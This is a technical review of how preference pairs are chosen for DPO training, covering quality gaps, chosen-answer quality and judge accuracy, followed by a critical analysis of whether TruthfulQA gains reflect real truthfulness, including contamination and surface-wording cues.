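Removing the 15 smallest models eliminated the gain on TruthfulQA, while removing the 15 largest reduced it by only 2.9 points. This is likely because large models rarely write an answer bad enough to create a wide gap between the two answers' ratings, though the researchers don't give the ratings for these smaller pools. Removing the large models had a much bigger effect on AlpacaEval 2, where the gain fell from 24.0 points to 10.5.

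Choosing pairs with wide gaps also reduces the amount of data needed. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave a better mean score than 60,000 pairs from Random or UltraFeedback's rule. This mostly reduces the judging, because all 30 models still have to answer each prompt.

### Can two weak answers improve a stronger model?

Geng and colleagues go further than saying that gaps are useful. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference between the two answers in a pair even if it already writes better answers than both.

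The first test of this used an easily counted feature, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer, was trained on answers with two or three.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
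| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the examples, so the number of headings fell. DPO moved it in the direction from the worse example to the better one, but went far past both, until the model turned almost every word into a heading. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows a risk when chosen answers are slightly longer or more elaborate than rejected ones, because DPO can exaggerate those differences too.

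Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a proof for a much simpler system, a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes. Each classifier corresponds to a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the ideal one, θ*. Let *c* and *r* be the unit directions of the two teachers that supply the chosen and the rejected labels, and let α_c and α_r be the cosines of their angles with θ*. Training moves the student towards *c* and away from *r*, and the useful part of that movement is

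$$\langle c - r,\ \theta^* \rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r.$$

The useful part of the student's movement is positive whenever the teacher behind the chosen labels is the more accurate one, even if both are poor. Cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 give the same useful movement, 0.2, as cosines of 0.9 and 0.7. The teachers' mistakes also push the student sideways, and training can do harm if that push reinforces the student's own mistakes. This is unlikely in a space with many dimensions, so the student usually improves, provided that training stops before the sideways movement builds up. A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, so the proof shows that the mechanism is possible but not that it explains DPO's results.

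The most realistic test again starts from the SFT version of Tulu 3. Geng and colleagues took the prompts from TuluDPO, replaced all the answers with answers from two small models, and always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen.

| Preference pairs | TruthfulQA | IFEval | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8 | 71.3 | 76.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 52.1 | 72.5 | 79.8 | 15.8 |
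| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 54.2 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.7 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 36.1 |
| TuluDPO | 56.1 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 32.8 |

The pairs from the 3B and 1.5B Qwen models did about as well as TuluDPO, although GPT-4o rated their chosen answers lower on average (3.98 compared with 4.44). The weakest pairs, from the 1.5B and 0.5B models, are a better test of the hypothesis. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 46.5 on TruthfulQA and 66.2 on GSM8K, and the 0.5B model scores lower on both, but training on their answers raised the starting model's scores by 5.3 and 3.8 points. Copying the chosen answers can't easily explain these gains, because the model that wrote those answers was no better than the model being trained.

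Labelling answers by model size is crude, since the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels for the best Qwen pairs. When Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels instead, TruthfulQA rose from 57.7 to 62.4 and IFEval from 78.6 to 79.5. The TruthfulQA gain of 4.7 points is close to the 4.5 points that Djuhera and colleagues obtained on three datasets by removing disputed pairs. These results are good evidence that correct labels matter for TruthfulQA, whoever wrote the answers.

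### How wide does the gap need to be?

Geng and colleagues trained the model on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The average score over 11 benchmarks rose with the quality gap between the paired answers until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's scale from 1 to 5, and then levelled off.

Two pairings made the model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model, and the rejected answers came from either the 32B or the 14B model. During training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell, which the DPO loss allows. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both answers are much better than anything the starting model would write, lowering their probabilities discourages good behaviour.

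A threshold of 0.55 is hard to reconcile with ActiveUltraFeedback, where gaps of almost 1 gave small gains. However, the judges and the benchmarks in the averages differ, and the two gaps measure different things. With Random, the judge labels the pair after seeing both answers, so the better-rated answer is always the chosen one, and even a mixture of large and tiny differences has a substantial average. With labels by size, the chosen answer is sometimes the worse-rated one, which lowers the average, so a gap of 0.55 may be the average of larger differences in both directions.

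The consistency of the differences between chosen and rejected answers may matter as well as their size. Under Random, the same model can write the chosen answer for one prompt and the rejected answer for the next, so differences in style partly cancel out. In the Qwen pairings, every difference between the two models points the same way in every pair. DRTS and MaxMin probably have some of this consistency too, since very large models supply many of the chosen answers and very small ones many of the rejected. Neither experiment separates the effect of a wide gap from that of a consistent one. A further experiment could do so by using pairs with equally wide gaps in which each model appears as chosen and as rejected equally often.

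### Does the quality of the chosen answer matter more than the gap?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen answer matters and that the quality of the rejected answer has relatively little effect. They again used the same starting model. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected five answers and ranked them from best to worst with a Skywork reward model. They then varied either the chosen or the rejected answer while keeping the other fixed, and averaged the scores over three runs.

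The gaps in the table are differences in average reward. Reward has no fixed limits, so these gaps can't be compared with gaps on a 1-to-5 scale.

| Chosen | Rejected | Gap in reward | TruthfulQA | IFEval | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 46.8 | 74.3 | 76.8 | 12.7 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 62.2 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 58.6 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 34.5 |
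| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 59.4 | 76.7 | 80.2 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 58.7 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 61.3 | 77.0 | 79.5 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 58.0 | 75.8 | 78.6 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 56.1 | 76.5 | 79.3 | 25.8 |

The AlpacaEval 2 results fit their claim. The score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 when the best answer was the chosen one, whatever the rejected answer was, and was never above 30.9 when the chosen answer was weaker.

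TruthfulQA doesn't follow this pattern. Pairing the second-best answer with the worst gave a score of 61.3, higher than pairing the best answer with anything except the worst. On this benchmark, using the worst answer as the rejected one helped more than using the best answer, instead of the second-best, as the chosen one. Scores on IFEval and GSM8K changed too little to support a firm conclusion.

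The experiment also has a weakness. Improving the chosen answer while the rejected one stays the same widens the gap too, so the bottom three rows don't show the effect of chosen quality alone. Pan and colleagues separated the two in a further experiment. When they kept the gap at about 3.5 and raised the average reward of the chosen answers from −5.15 to −2.98, AlpacaEval 2 rose by 8.7 points, IFEval by 3.1 and GSM8K by 0.7. When they kept the chosen answers fixed and widened the gap from 1.9 to 3.5, AlpacaEval 2 rose by only 1.4 and IFEval by 0.4, and GSM8K hardly changed. This is strong evidence that better chosen answers raise AlpacaEval 2 scores even when the gap stays the same, but the main doubt remains because they give no TruthfulQA scores for this experiment.

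Pan and colleagues also ran ordinary SFT on the best answers alone, without any rejected answers. TruthfulQA rose from 46.8 to 57.1 and AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7 to 35.8, while IFEval fell from 74.3 to 74.1. Imitating good answers therefore produced about two thirds of the TruthfulQA gain from the best-and-worst pairs and nearly all of the AlpacaEval 2 gain. IFEval improved only when the model also saw bad answers.

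Much of the dispute comes from the choice of benchmark. Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval 2, where scores depend strongly on the quality of the chosen answers. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers helps little once they match the starting model's own level, but they used an average of 11 tests, of which AlpacaEval 2 is only one. The ActiveUltraFeedback results fit both findings, since removing the largest models lowered scores far more on AlpacaEval 2 than on TruthfulQA. Both sides agree that a model learns little from a pair of nearly identical answers.

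### Is the chosen answer a ceiling?

Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for putting the chosen answer first. Let π_w and π_l be the probabilities with which an answer appears among the chosen and the rejected answers to a prompt. If the two are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss has the form

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left( \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

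If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the starting model, the last term cancels with π_l, leaving only π_w. The trained model would then write answers just like the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is unreasonable to expect a model to write much better answers than the chosen ones it was trained on.

This doesn't follow for the values of β that developers normally use. Suppose 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected answers cite evidence, and the starting model cites it in half of its answers. The odds of citing evidence are 1.5 among the chosen answers and 0.67 among the rejected, a ratio of 2.25. With β = 1, the formula gives a model that cites evidence in 69% of its answers. With β = 0.1, the value that Pan and colleagues used, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, about 3,300, and the model cites evidence in nearly every answer.

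The effect is smaller in practice because training stops long before the loss reaches its minimum. But the formula predicts that DPO will exaggerate whatever separates chosen from rejected answers, much as Geng and colleagues saw with the headings. The model can therefore become more accurate than its examples if the answers differ in accuracy, but it can also exaggerate the style of the chosen answers if they differ in style.

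### Are moderate gaps or difficult pairs better?

Pairs with the widest gap between answers aren't always the best training material. In ActiveUltraFeedback, MaxMin had the widest gap of all but the lowest mean gain of the four leading rules, and it lowered the IFEval score. Pan and colleagues note that some earlier studies favour large gaps and others favour moderate ones.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, favour moderate gaps. They also started from the SFT version of Tulu 3, collected answers from 17 open models, and had a language model score them from 0 to 9. They recommend pairs whose scores differ by two or three points, equivalent to roughly 0.9 to 1.3 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That is wider than the gap at which Geng and colleagues saw gains level off, but narrower than DeltaQwen's.

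They also recommend that both answers score at least 8. The scale ends at 9, so two such answers can differ by at most one point, and no pair can meet both conditions as stated. He and colleagues attribute an average improvement of 2.46 points to better pairs, but this figure combines the effects of the gap, the absolute scores and the mixture of answers from the starting model and other models, so the effect of a moderate gap alone can't be determined from it.

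The benchmarks limit the comparison further. He and colleagues used MT-Bench, ArenaHard, AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, in which LLM judges score chat answers, along with LiveBench and the Eurus suite, which cover subjects such as mathematics and coding. They didn't use TruthfulQA, so their advice can't be extended to it.

Another idea is to look for difficult pairs, ones that the model can't yet tell apart. DPO already does this to some extent. The force with which a pair changes the model is proportional to

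$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big),$$

where β(Δ_w − Δ_l) is the implicit reward gap, the model's own estimate of how much better the chosen answer is. At the start of training this gap is zero for every pair, and the force is 0.5. Once the gap reaches 1.0, the force has fallen to 0.27, so pairs that the model has learned to separate gradually lose their influence. Developers could go further and discard the easy pairs beforehand. To measure the implicit gap they would need a model that has already been through some DPO, since it is zero for all pairs until then.

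A small implicit gap can be useful if the better answer is better in a subtle way that the model has yet to learn. But the gap may also be small because the two answers are equally good or the label is wrong. Removing disputed labels raised TruthfulQA scores in experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, so selecting difficult pairs could easily bring in harmful ones.

ActiveUltraFeedback provides little evidence that difficult pairs, as its own rules measure difficulty, make better training material. InfoMax selected uncertain comparisons, which came mostly from small, erratic models whose chosen answers averaged only 3.67. DTS and MaxMinLCB produced pairs of excellent answers that were close in quality. None of the three raised the mean score by more than 2.3 points. However, these rules used an outside judge's ratings, and a pair that is difficult for a judge may not be difficult for the model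 in training.

He and colleagues did find a benefit from finer distinctions, but they selected prompts rather than pairs. They compared prompts on which different models' answers had similar scores with prompts on which the scores varied widely. Training on the low-variance prompts gave better results, including a score 3.7 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. Low-variance prompts can still produce pairs with wide gaps, so this result doesn't show that narrow gaps are better. For example, answers with scores of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 would fall into the low-variance group, although the best and worst are three points apart.

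### Do these rules hold for other training methods?

A pair that works well with DPO may be no better than others with another method. Melikidze and colleagues also trained the same starting model on the same datasets with SimPO, which scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model. With SimPO, UltraFeedback's rule and DRTS gave the same mean gain, 18.1 points, and almost the same gain on TruthfulQA, 16.3 and 16.2 points. Random's mean gain was 16.6 points, higher than DeltaQwen's 14.5.

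So the large advantage of wide gaps is specific to DPO with these settings, and pairs with narrower gaps contain more usable information than the DPO results suggest. Still, MaxMinLCB gained less than a point with SimPO. The researchers attribute DeltaQwen's weaker results to a lack of variety, as it always compares the same two models. DeltaQwen's pairs were also weaker for training reward models, raising the RewardBench 2 score by 10.0 points, compared with 27.8 for random pairs.

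### Does a more accurate judge give better labels?

Every measure of quality in these experiments depends on a judge, and scores on tests such as RewardBench 2 are an unreliable way to choose one. Melikidze and colleagues tried a Skywork reward model that scored 83.9% on RewardBench 2, compared with 74.4% for the Qwen judge. In early experiments, models trained on the Skywork model's labels did significantly worse, so the researchers kept the Qwen judge. They give no figures for this comparison.

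He et al. compared labels from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 84.0 on the original RewardBench, with labels from a different Skywork model, which scored 94.3. Training on the Llama model's labels gave an average result 1.4 points higher.

Pan and colleagues, by contrast, took 10,000 prompts on which a reward model and an LLM judge ranked the answers differently, and report better results from training on the reward model's rankings. The reward model was the same version of Skywork that did worse for He and colleagues. Differences in the LLM judges, prompts and benchmarks may all have contributed to the disagreement, and Pan and colleagues don't publish the scores.

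One possible reason for such reversals is that a judge's extreme errors affect pair selection more than they affect its RewardBench score. A judge can do well on RewardBench by recognising the right answer among a few candidates. A rule like MaxMin takes the highest- and lowest-scoring of 30 answers, so it tends to pick the ones the judge has misjudged most badly. Even if such errors are rare, they could spoil many pairs while the judge still scores well on RewardBench.

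An overall score also hides weaknesses in particular skills. The Qwen judge scored 85.1% on the factual part of RewardBench 2 but only 36.9% on the part about following precise instructions, where the Skywork model scored 65.6%. This may help explain why wide gaps in the Qwen judge's ratings were associated with large gains on TruthfulQA but no consistent gain on IFEval.

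## Does a higher TruthfulQA score show a more truthful model?

Wide quality gaps and correct labels both raised TruthfulQA scores, by as much as 15 points in one experiment. The trained models may not tell the truth much more often, however, because most of these scores come from the probabilities a model gives to prewritten answers, and DPO can change those probabilities without teaching the model any facts.

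### What the questions test

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed *TruthfulQA* to measure what they call imitative falsehoods, false statements that a model makes because people often write them. It has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that it can help. The largest version of GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck when asked what happens if you smash a mirror.

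TruthfulQA's questions were aimed at GPT-3 in particular. A first batch was tried on the model, and the questions that it consistently answered correctly were thrown out, which left 437. Another 380 were written using that experience but weren't tested on the model. The benchmark therefore tests for the weaknesses of one model from 2020, and it covers a narrow part of truthfulness.

TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that answered "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also checked whether answers were informative. Their best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% both truthfully and informatively. The figures for a human participant were 94% and 87%.

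Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller, and in the multiple-choice form no model did significantly better than guessing. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline with size to larger models learning more of what people write, including misconceptions. In more recent tests the highest scorers are often the most capable models, so the pattern no longer holds in general. But the earlier result shows that a model can score higher on these questions by being worse at predicting what people usually say.

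### Four ways to score the same questions

Each question comes with a list of true and false reference answers, and researchers have used these lists in several ways.

| Version | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MC1 | Gives a probability to one true answer and to several false ones | Share of questions on which the true answer is the most probable |
| MC2 | Gives a probability to every listed answer, true and false | Average share of the probability that goes to true answers |
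| Generated answer | Writes its own answer | Share of answers that a person or an LLM judge marks as true |
| Two-choice | Picks between one true and one false answer | Share of questions on which it picks the true one |

For MC2, let *T* be the set of true answers to a question *x* and *F* the set of false ones. The score for that question is

$$\text{MC2}(x) = \frac{\sum_{y \in T} \pi(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y \in T} \pi(y \mid x) + \sum_{y \in F} \pi(y \mid x)}.$$

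The table below works through an invented question, whether people use only a tenth of their brains. The probabilities are in millionths because the model is unlikely to produce any particular sentence. Suppose training teaches the model nothing about brains but doubles the probability of every answer that begins with "No".

| Listed answer | Status | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
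| No, people use almost all of their brains. | True | 3 | 6 |
| No, that is a myth. | True | 1 | 2 |
| Yes, people use only a tenth of their brains. | False | 4 | 4 |
| People use about ten per cent of their brains. | False | 2 | 2 |
| **MC1** (first true answer against the false ones) | | 0 | 1 |
| **MC2** | | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Before training, the true answers have a total probability of 4 millionths, out of 10 millionths for all the answers, so MC2 is 0.40. After training, they have 8 millionths out of 14, so MC2 is 0.57. MC1 rises from 0 to 1 because the first answer becomes more probable than the most probable false one.

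The result also depends on how many paraphrases the list contains. If the list had included one more wording of the false answer, with a probability of 2 millionths, MC2 would have started at 0.33 for the same model.

MC2 depends only on the answers' relative probabilities. If training halved the probabilities of the true answers and cut those of the false ones to a fifth, the score would rise to 0.625, although the model would be less likely to write any of the four. The DPO loss permits this kind of change, and a multiple-choice score can't show which other responses gained the lost probability. A model could therefore do better on MC2 and still write a false answer when asked.

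Written answers avoid this problem, but they are harder to score. Lin and colleagues had people judge them, and also trained a version of GPT-3 as a judge. Its verdicts matched the human ones 90 to 96% of the time on answers from models it hadn't seen. Some studies instead measure how closely the wording matches the reference answers. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes one such score, which takes the answer's greatest similarity to a true reference and subtracts its greatest similarity to a false one. A true answer in unusual words can get a low score.

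Most of the gains reported so far are probably changes in MC2. Djuhera and colleagues ran the benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboards, public rankings of open models, the first of which used MC2. Their Llama model scored 46.84 before DPO. Geng and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both report 46.8 for the SFT version of Tulu 3, which has the same base model and the same kind of SFT data. All three studies therefore probably used the same version of the test.

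### Can wording alone raise the score?

In the worked example, a preference for "No" raised MC2 because both true answers began with it. On a question where the "No" answers were false, the same change would have lowered MC2 by the same amount, from 0.60 to 0.43. Over the whole benchmark, a tendency to contradict the question raises the score only if true answers contradict it more often than false ones do.

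TruthfulQA's true and false answers differ in style. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined the 790 questions of the two-choice version. Its project page reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. True answers are also slightly longer and contain slightly more hedging.

To test how well these differences predict whether an answer is true, Namjoo and colleagues trained a very simple classifier on six features of each answer, covering negation, hedging, length and variety of words. Its input included neither the questions nor any facts about the world. It still classified 68.9% of the answers correctly as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the count of negations lowered its accuracy to 62.5%, a much larger drop than removing any other single feature caused.

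Their result needs careful interpretation, as they acknowledge. Most TruthfulQA questions are about misconceptions, so "No" is often the right way to begin an answer, and a model that had become more truthful would begin that way more often. The score can't distinguish a more truthful model from one that has only become more inclined to disagree.

DPO could easily produce the second kind of model. Judges may prefer answers that correct a mistaken premise or add a caution, and DPO tends to exaggerate whatever separates chosen answers from rejected ones. A few thousand pairs in which the chosen answer begins by correcting the user might be enough to make corrective wording more probable on all subjects, including those where the model has no information about what is true.

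Namjoo and colleagues' work suggests a way to test this. They removed the pairs that contributed most to surface differences between true and false answers, leaving 476 questions. They then measured how well a classifier could separate true answers from false ones using AUC, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.528 on the remaining questions, compared with 0.715 on the full set. Researchers could score a model on both sets before and after DPO. If the gain nearly disappeared on the smaller set, wording would be the likely cause. If the gain remained, the usual explanation would look much stronger.

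### Does the odd-one-out shortcut matter here?

A better-known criticism of TruthfulQA is less relevant to DPO. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) and Mark Kurzeja showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice format without seeing the questions. The tree discards any option that implies another, because only one option can be correct. It also looks for the option that differs most from the rest, because several false options often repeat the same misconception in different words.

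Reaching 79.6% accuracy requires applying both rules perfectly. When the researchers had a Google Gemini model apply them to the 256 questions they examined, its accuracy was 66.6%, which is still about three times that of random guessing.

But a model can use these rules only if it sees all the options together. The original MC1 and MC2 measure the probability of each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options. Many developers now show a chatbot the whole list and ask it to choose, and the criticism applies fully to their results. The rules don't explain gains in MC2 after DPO, but a preference for negation or hedging could, because it can affect each answer's probability on its own.

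In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) released the two-choice version in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Each question has one false answer, chosen to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the true answer in format and length. When they compared models on the old and new formats, nearly all did better with two choices. If models had been using the extra options as clues, they should have done better on the longer lists. Evans, Chua and Lin conclude that past results are likely valid, although the comparison addresses only the odd-one-out shortcut.

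The surface audit shows that the newer version still contains some clues. Namjoo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 83% on this version after training on the answer choices alone. Part of that score may reflect real knowledge, because a model that has learned that mirrors have no effect on luck can recognise the false answer without reading the question.

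### Did the models train on the test?

UltraFeedback raises a separate doubt, because Cui and colleagues included all 817 TruthfulQA questions among its prompts. The questions make up only about 1.3% of those prompts, but Lin and colleagues had meant the whole benchmark as a test set and had even asked researchers not to tune their prompts on it.

The benchmark's answers may have leaked into the preference data along with its questions. Cui and colleagues chose TruthfulQA partly because it comes with reference answers, which would make it easier for GPT-4 to judge whether a model's expressed uncertainty was justified. If GPT-4 used those answers in its ratings, the labels on these pairs contain information from the answer key. DPO would then push the model towards the listed true answers and away from the listed false ones, on the same questions used in the test.

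The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this overlap among several known cases of contamination. Another is the overlap in mathematics problems between the NuminaMath training set and the MATH benchmark. Researchers found these cases by searching training prompts for runs of eight words or word pieces that also occur in the test questions. This method misses paraphrases, but here the questions were exact copies.

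UltraFeedback includes questions from TruthfulQA, but cleaned copies leave them out, so it matters which copy a study used. The overlap is harmless in some studies, such as that of Sun and colleagues, who kept all the prompts but measured only AlpacaEval 2 scores.

It is harder to tell how much the leak raises scores. In the comparison of five datasets on Llama, UltraFeedback raised TruthfulQA by only 3.4 points, less than every other dataset except HelpSteer. If a few hundred leaked questions were enough for a large gain, UltraFeedback should have raised the score more. The argument is weak, though, because TuluDPO shares many prompts with UltraFeedback and may have some of the same advantage.

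Contamination could also distort comparisons between pair selection rules, even though ActiveUltraFeedback applied every rule to the same prompts. The model would learn leaked answers more effectively from pairs that contrast a very good answer with a very bad one. Rules that choose such pairs would then gain most on TruthfulQA even if the model learned nothing that applied to other questions. This could have happened only if the leaked questions were still in the prompts.

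A controlled experiment could measure the size of the effect. To find ways of correcting for leaks at test time, *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) adds TruthfulQA questions to a model's fine-tuning data, including each question one, three or five times, and then tests the model on some of the same questions. The same design would work for DPO, with one run on all of UltraFeedback and another on a copy without the TruthfulQA prompts.

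### Why did pairs of computer programs raise the score?

Code-Preference-Pairs has no questions about misconceptions, yet DPO on it raised the Llama model's TruthfulQA score by 9.3 points, almost as much as TuluDPO did. The effect varied greatly when Djuhera and colleagues trained other models on the same pairs. The next table gives the changes in percentage points for all eight models on TruthfulQA and two other multiple-choice tests. ARC-C consists of difficult school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday description.

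| Starting model | TruthfulQA | ARC-C | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.3 | −9.9 | −7.0 |
| SmolLM-2-1.7B | +3.5 | −2.1 | −2.7 |
| Apertus-8B | +2.0 | −5.0 | −6.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +1.8 | −2.8 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Instella-3B | −0.3 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.4 | +0.3 | +1.9 |
| SmolLM-3-3B | −2.4 | −2.6 | −0.3 |

The large gain is an exception, since the average change for the other seven models is only 0.7 points. The Qwen model's TruthfulQA score changed little with any of the five datasets, and even TuluDPO raised it by only 2.8 points.

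It is very unlikely that the Llama model learned facts about health or law from faulty programs. Its score fell by 2.3 points on MMLU, the broad exam, and by nearly 10 on science questions. The three models that gained most on TruthfulQA also lost most on HellaSwag. HellaSwag rewards a model for finding the plausible continuation, and TruthfulQA's false answers are continuations that are plausible but untrue. Training on code may instead have made these models worse at predicting what people usually write, which would lower their HellaSwag scores and raise their TruthfulQA scores. Lin and colleagues saw something similar when small models outscored large ones.

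This is only a pattern among eight models, and scores on a third test of the same kind, WinoGrande, fell for all eight with no clear relation to their TruthfulQA scores. The code pairs may also have changed the models' style. In some pairs, both programs do the same thing but the chosen one has more comments, so the models could have learned to favour longer and more explanatory text. That preference would also help on TruthfulQA, where the true answers are slightly longer on average.

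TuluDPO improved the Llama model on nearly every benchmark, raising its ARC-C score by 3.0 points and its HellaSwag score by 4.4, while the other model became worse at most things except programming. Anyone who saw only the TruthfulQA scores would think the two models equally truthful.

### Does DPO make models more factual on other tests?

The preferred answer in preference data isn't always the true one. A judge could prefer a confident sentence naming Sydney as the capital of Australia to the bare word "Canberra". In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tried to correct such labels in pairs from Skywork's public preference data. They had GPT-4o-mini mark every answer as factual or not, then swapped the two answers in a pair if the chosen one was marked not factual and the rejected one was marked factual.

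They added more pairs by having a language model insert two or three subtle errors into correct answers while keeping the text fluent and confident. The two answers in each of these pairs should differ very little in style, which leaves truth as the main thing to learn, though a model might still learn to recognise traces of the rewriting. The final set has 45,000 pairs, and in 20,000 of them only the chosen answer is factual.

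Their method, F-DPO, also changes the loss. In the notation used earlier, it becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \lambda h)\big),$$

where *h* is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual and 0 otherwise. They set λ to 100. With β = 0.1, a pair that differs in factuality would start with a value of −10 inside the logistic function instead of 0. Its force on the model would be close to 1 instead of 0.5, and would stay above 0.5 until Δ_w − Δ_l reached 100. In effect, these pairs hardly ever stop pushing.

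Chaduvula and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on TruthfulQA after several kinds of training. ROUGE-L measures how much the wording of a generated answer overlaps with that of the reference answers.

| Training | MC1 | MC2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.315 |
| SFT | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.363 |
| SFT on factual answers | 0.393 | 0.296 | 0.383 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.472 | 0.362 | 0.318 |
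| F-DPO | 0.585 | 0.531 | 0.306 |

Ordinary DPO lowered MC1, which Chaduvula and colleagues take as confirmation that it harms factuality. But the drop amounts to only 14 of the 500 questions they used, and MC2 rose slightly. The gain from F-DPO is much larger and appears in both scores.

The scores look odd. MC2 is below MC1 in every row, and a third score, MC3, is identical to MC1 throughout. MC3 is usually the share of a question's true answers that are more probable than every false one. If each question had only one true answer in the list, MC3 would have to equal MC1, and MC2 would be the probability share of that single answer, which could easily be low. Chaduvula and colleagues may therefore have calculated all three scores from the MC1 lists, which have one true answer per question. If so, their MC2 values can't be compared with those in other papers. A smaller problem is that an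 accuracy over 500 questions must be a multiple of 0.002, and 0.585 isn't one, so the figure must be an average of several results or come from a different number of questions.

The training methods also rank differently on the two kinds of score. SFT on factual answers gave the closest match to the reference wording but a poor MC1, while F-DPO gave the best MC1 and the worst match. Neither kind of score directly measures whether the model's written answers were true.

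Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate written answers from 0 to 10 for factuality, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it scored below 5. They used held-out prompts from the same source as the training data, and the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers counted as hallucinations.

| Starting model | Held-out: before | Held-out: DPO | Held-out: F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | AlpacaEval: DPO | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
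|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |

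Ordinary DPO increased hallucinations in five of the seven models on the held-out prompts and in six on AlpacaEval. Many of the differences are small, but together they are a reason not to assume that preference training makes models more truthful by default. These results don't contradict the large TruthfulQA gains in other studies, which started from SFT models and used different preference pairs. Here, six of the models were instruction-tuned releases and the seventh was Qwen3-8B, and their developers had already trained all seven to answer questions.

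F-DPO did far better on the held-out prompts, where it beat ordinary DPO for every model and the starting model for all except Gemma-2-2B. On AlpacaEval, it beat the starting model in only four of seven cases, mostly by a few answers.

One reason for the contrast is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the test, so the models may have learned its particular standards. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of human raters on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but they also depended on things other than factual accuracy. For example, when asked for help in breaking an agency's encryption, the model trained with ordinary DPO complied and received a factuality score of 1, while the F-DPO model refused and received 9. Part of the fall in "hallucinations" therefore probably comes from more refusals of harmful requests.

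### Do factuality labels help, and what do they cost?

The best evidence for the labels themselves comes from a smaller comparison. Chaduvula and colleagues trained five models with the ordinary DPO loss, with and without swapping the wrongly ordered pairs. Swapping alone reduced hallucinations on the held-out prompts in all five:

| Starting model | Original order | Corrected order |
|---|---|---|
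| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.8% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.0% | 26.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 6.4% |

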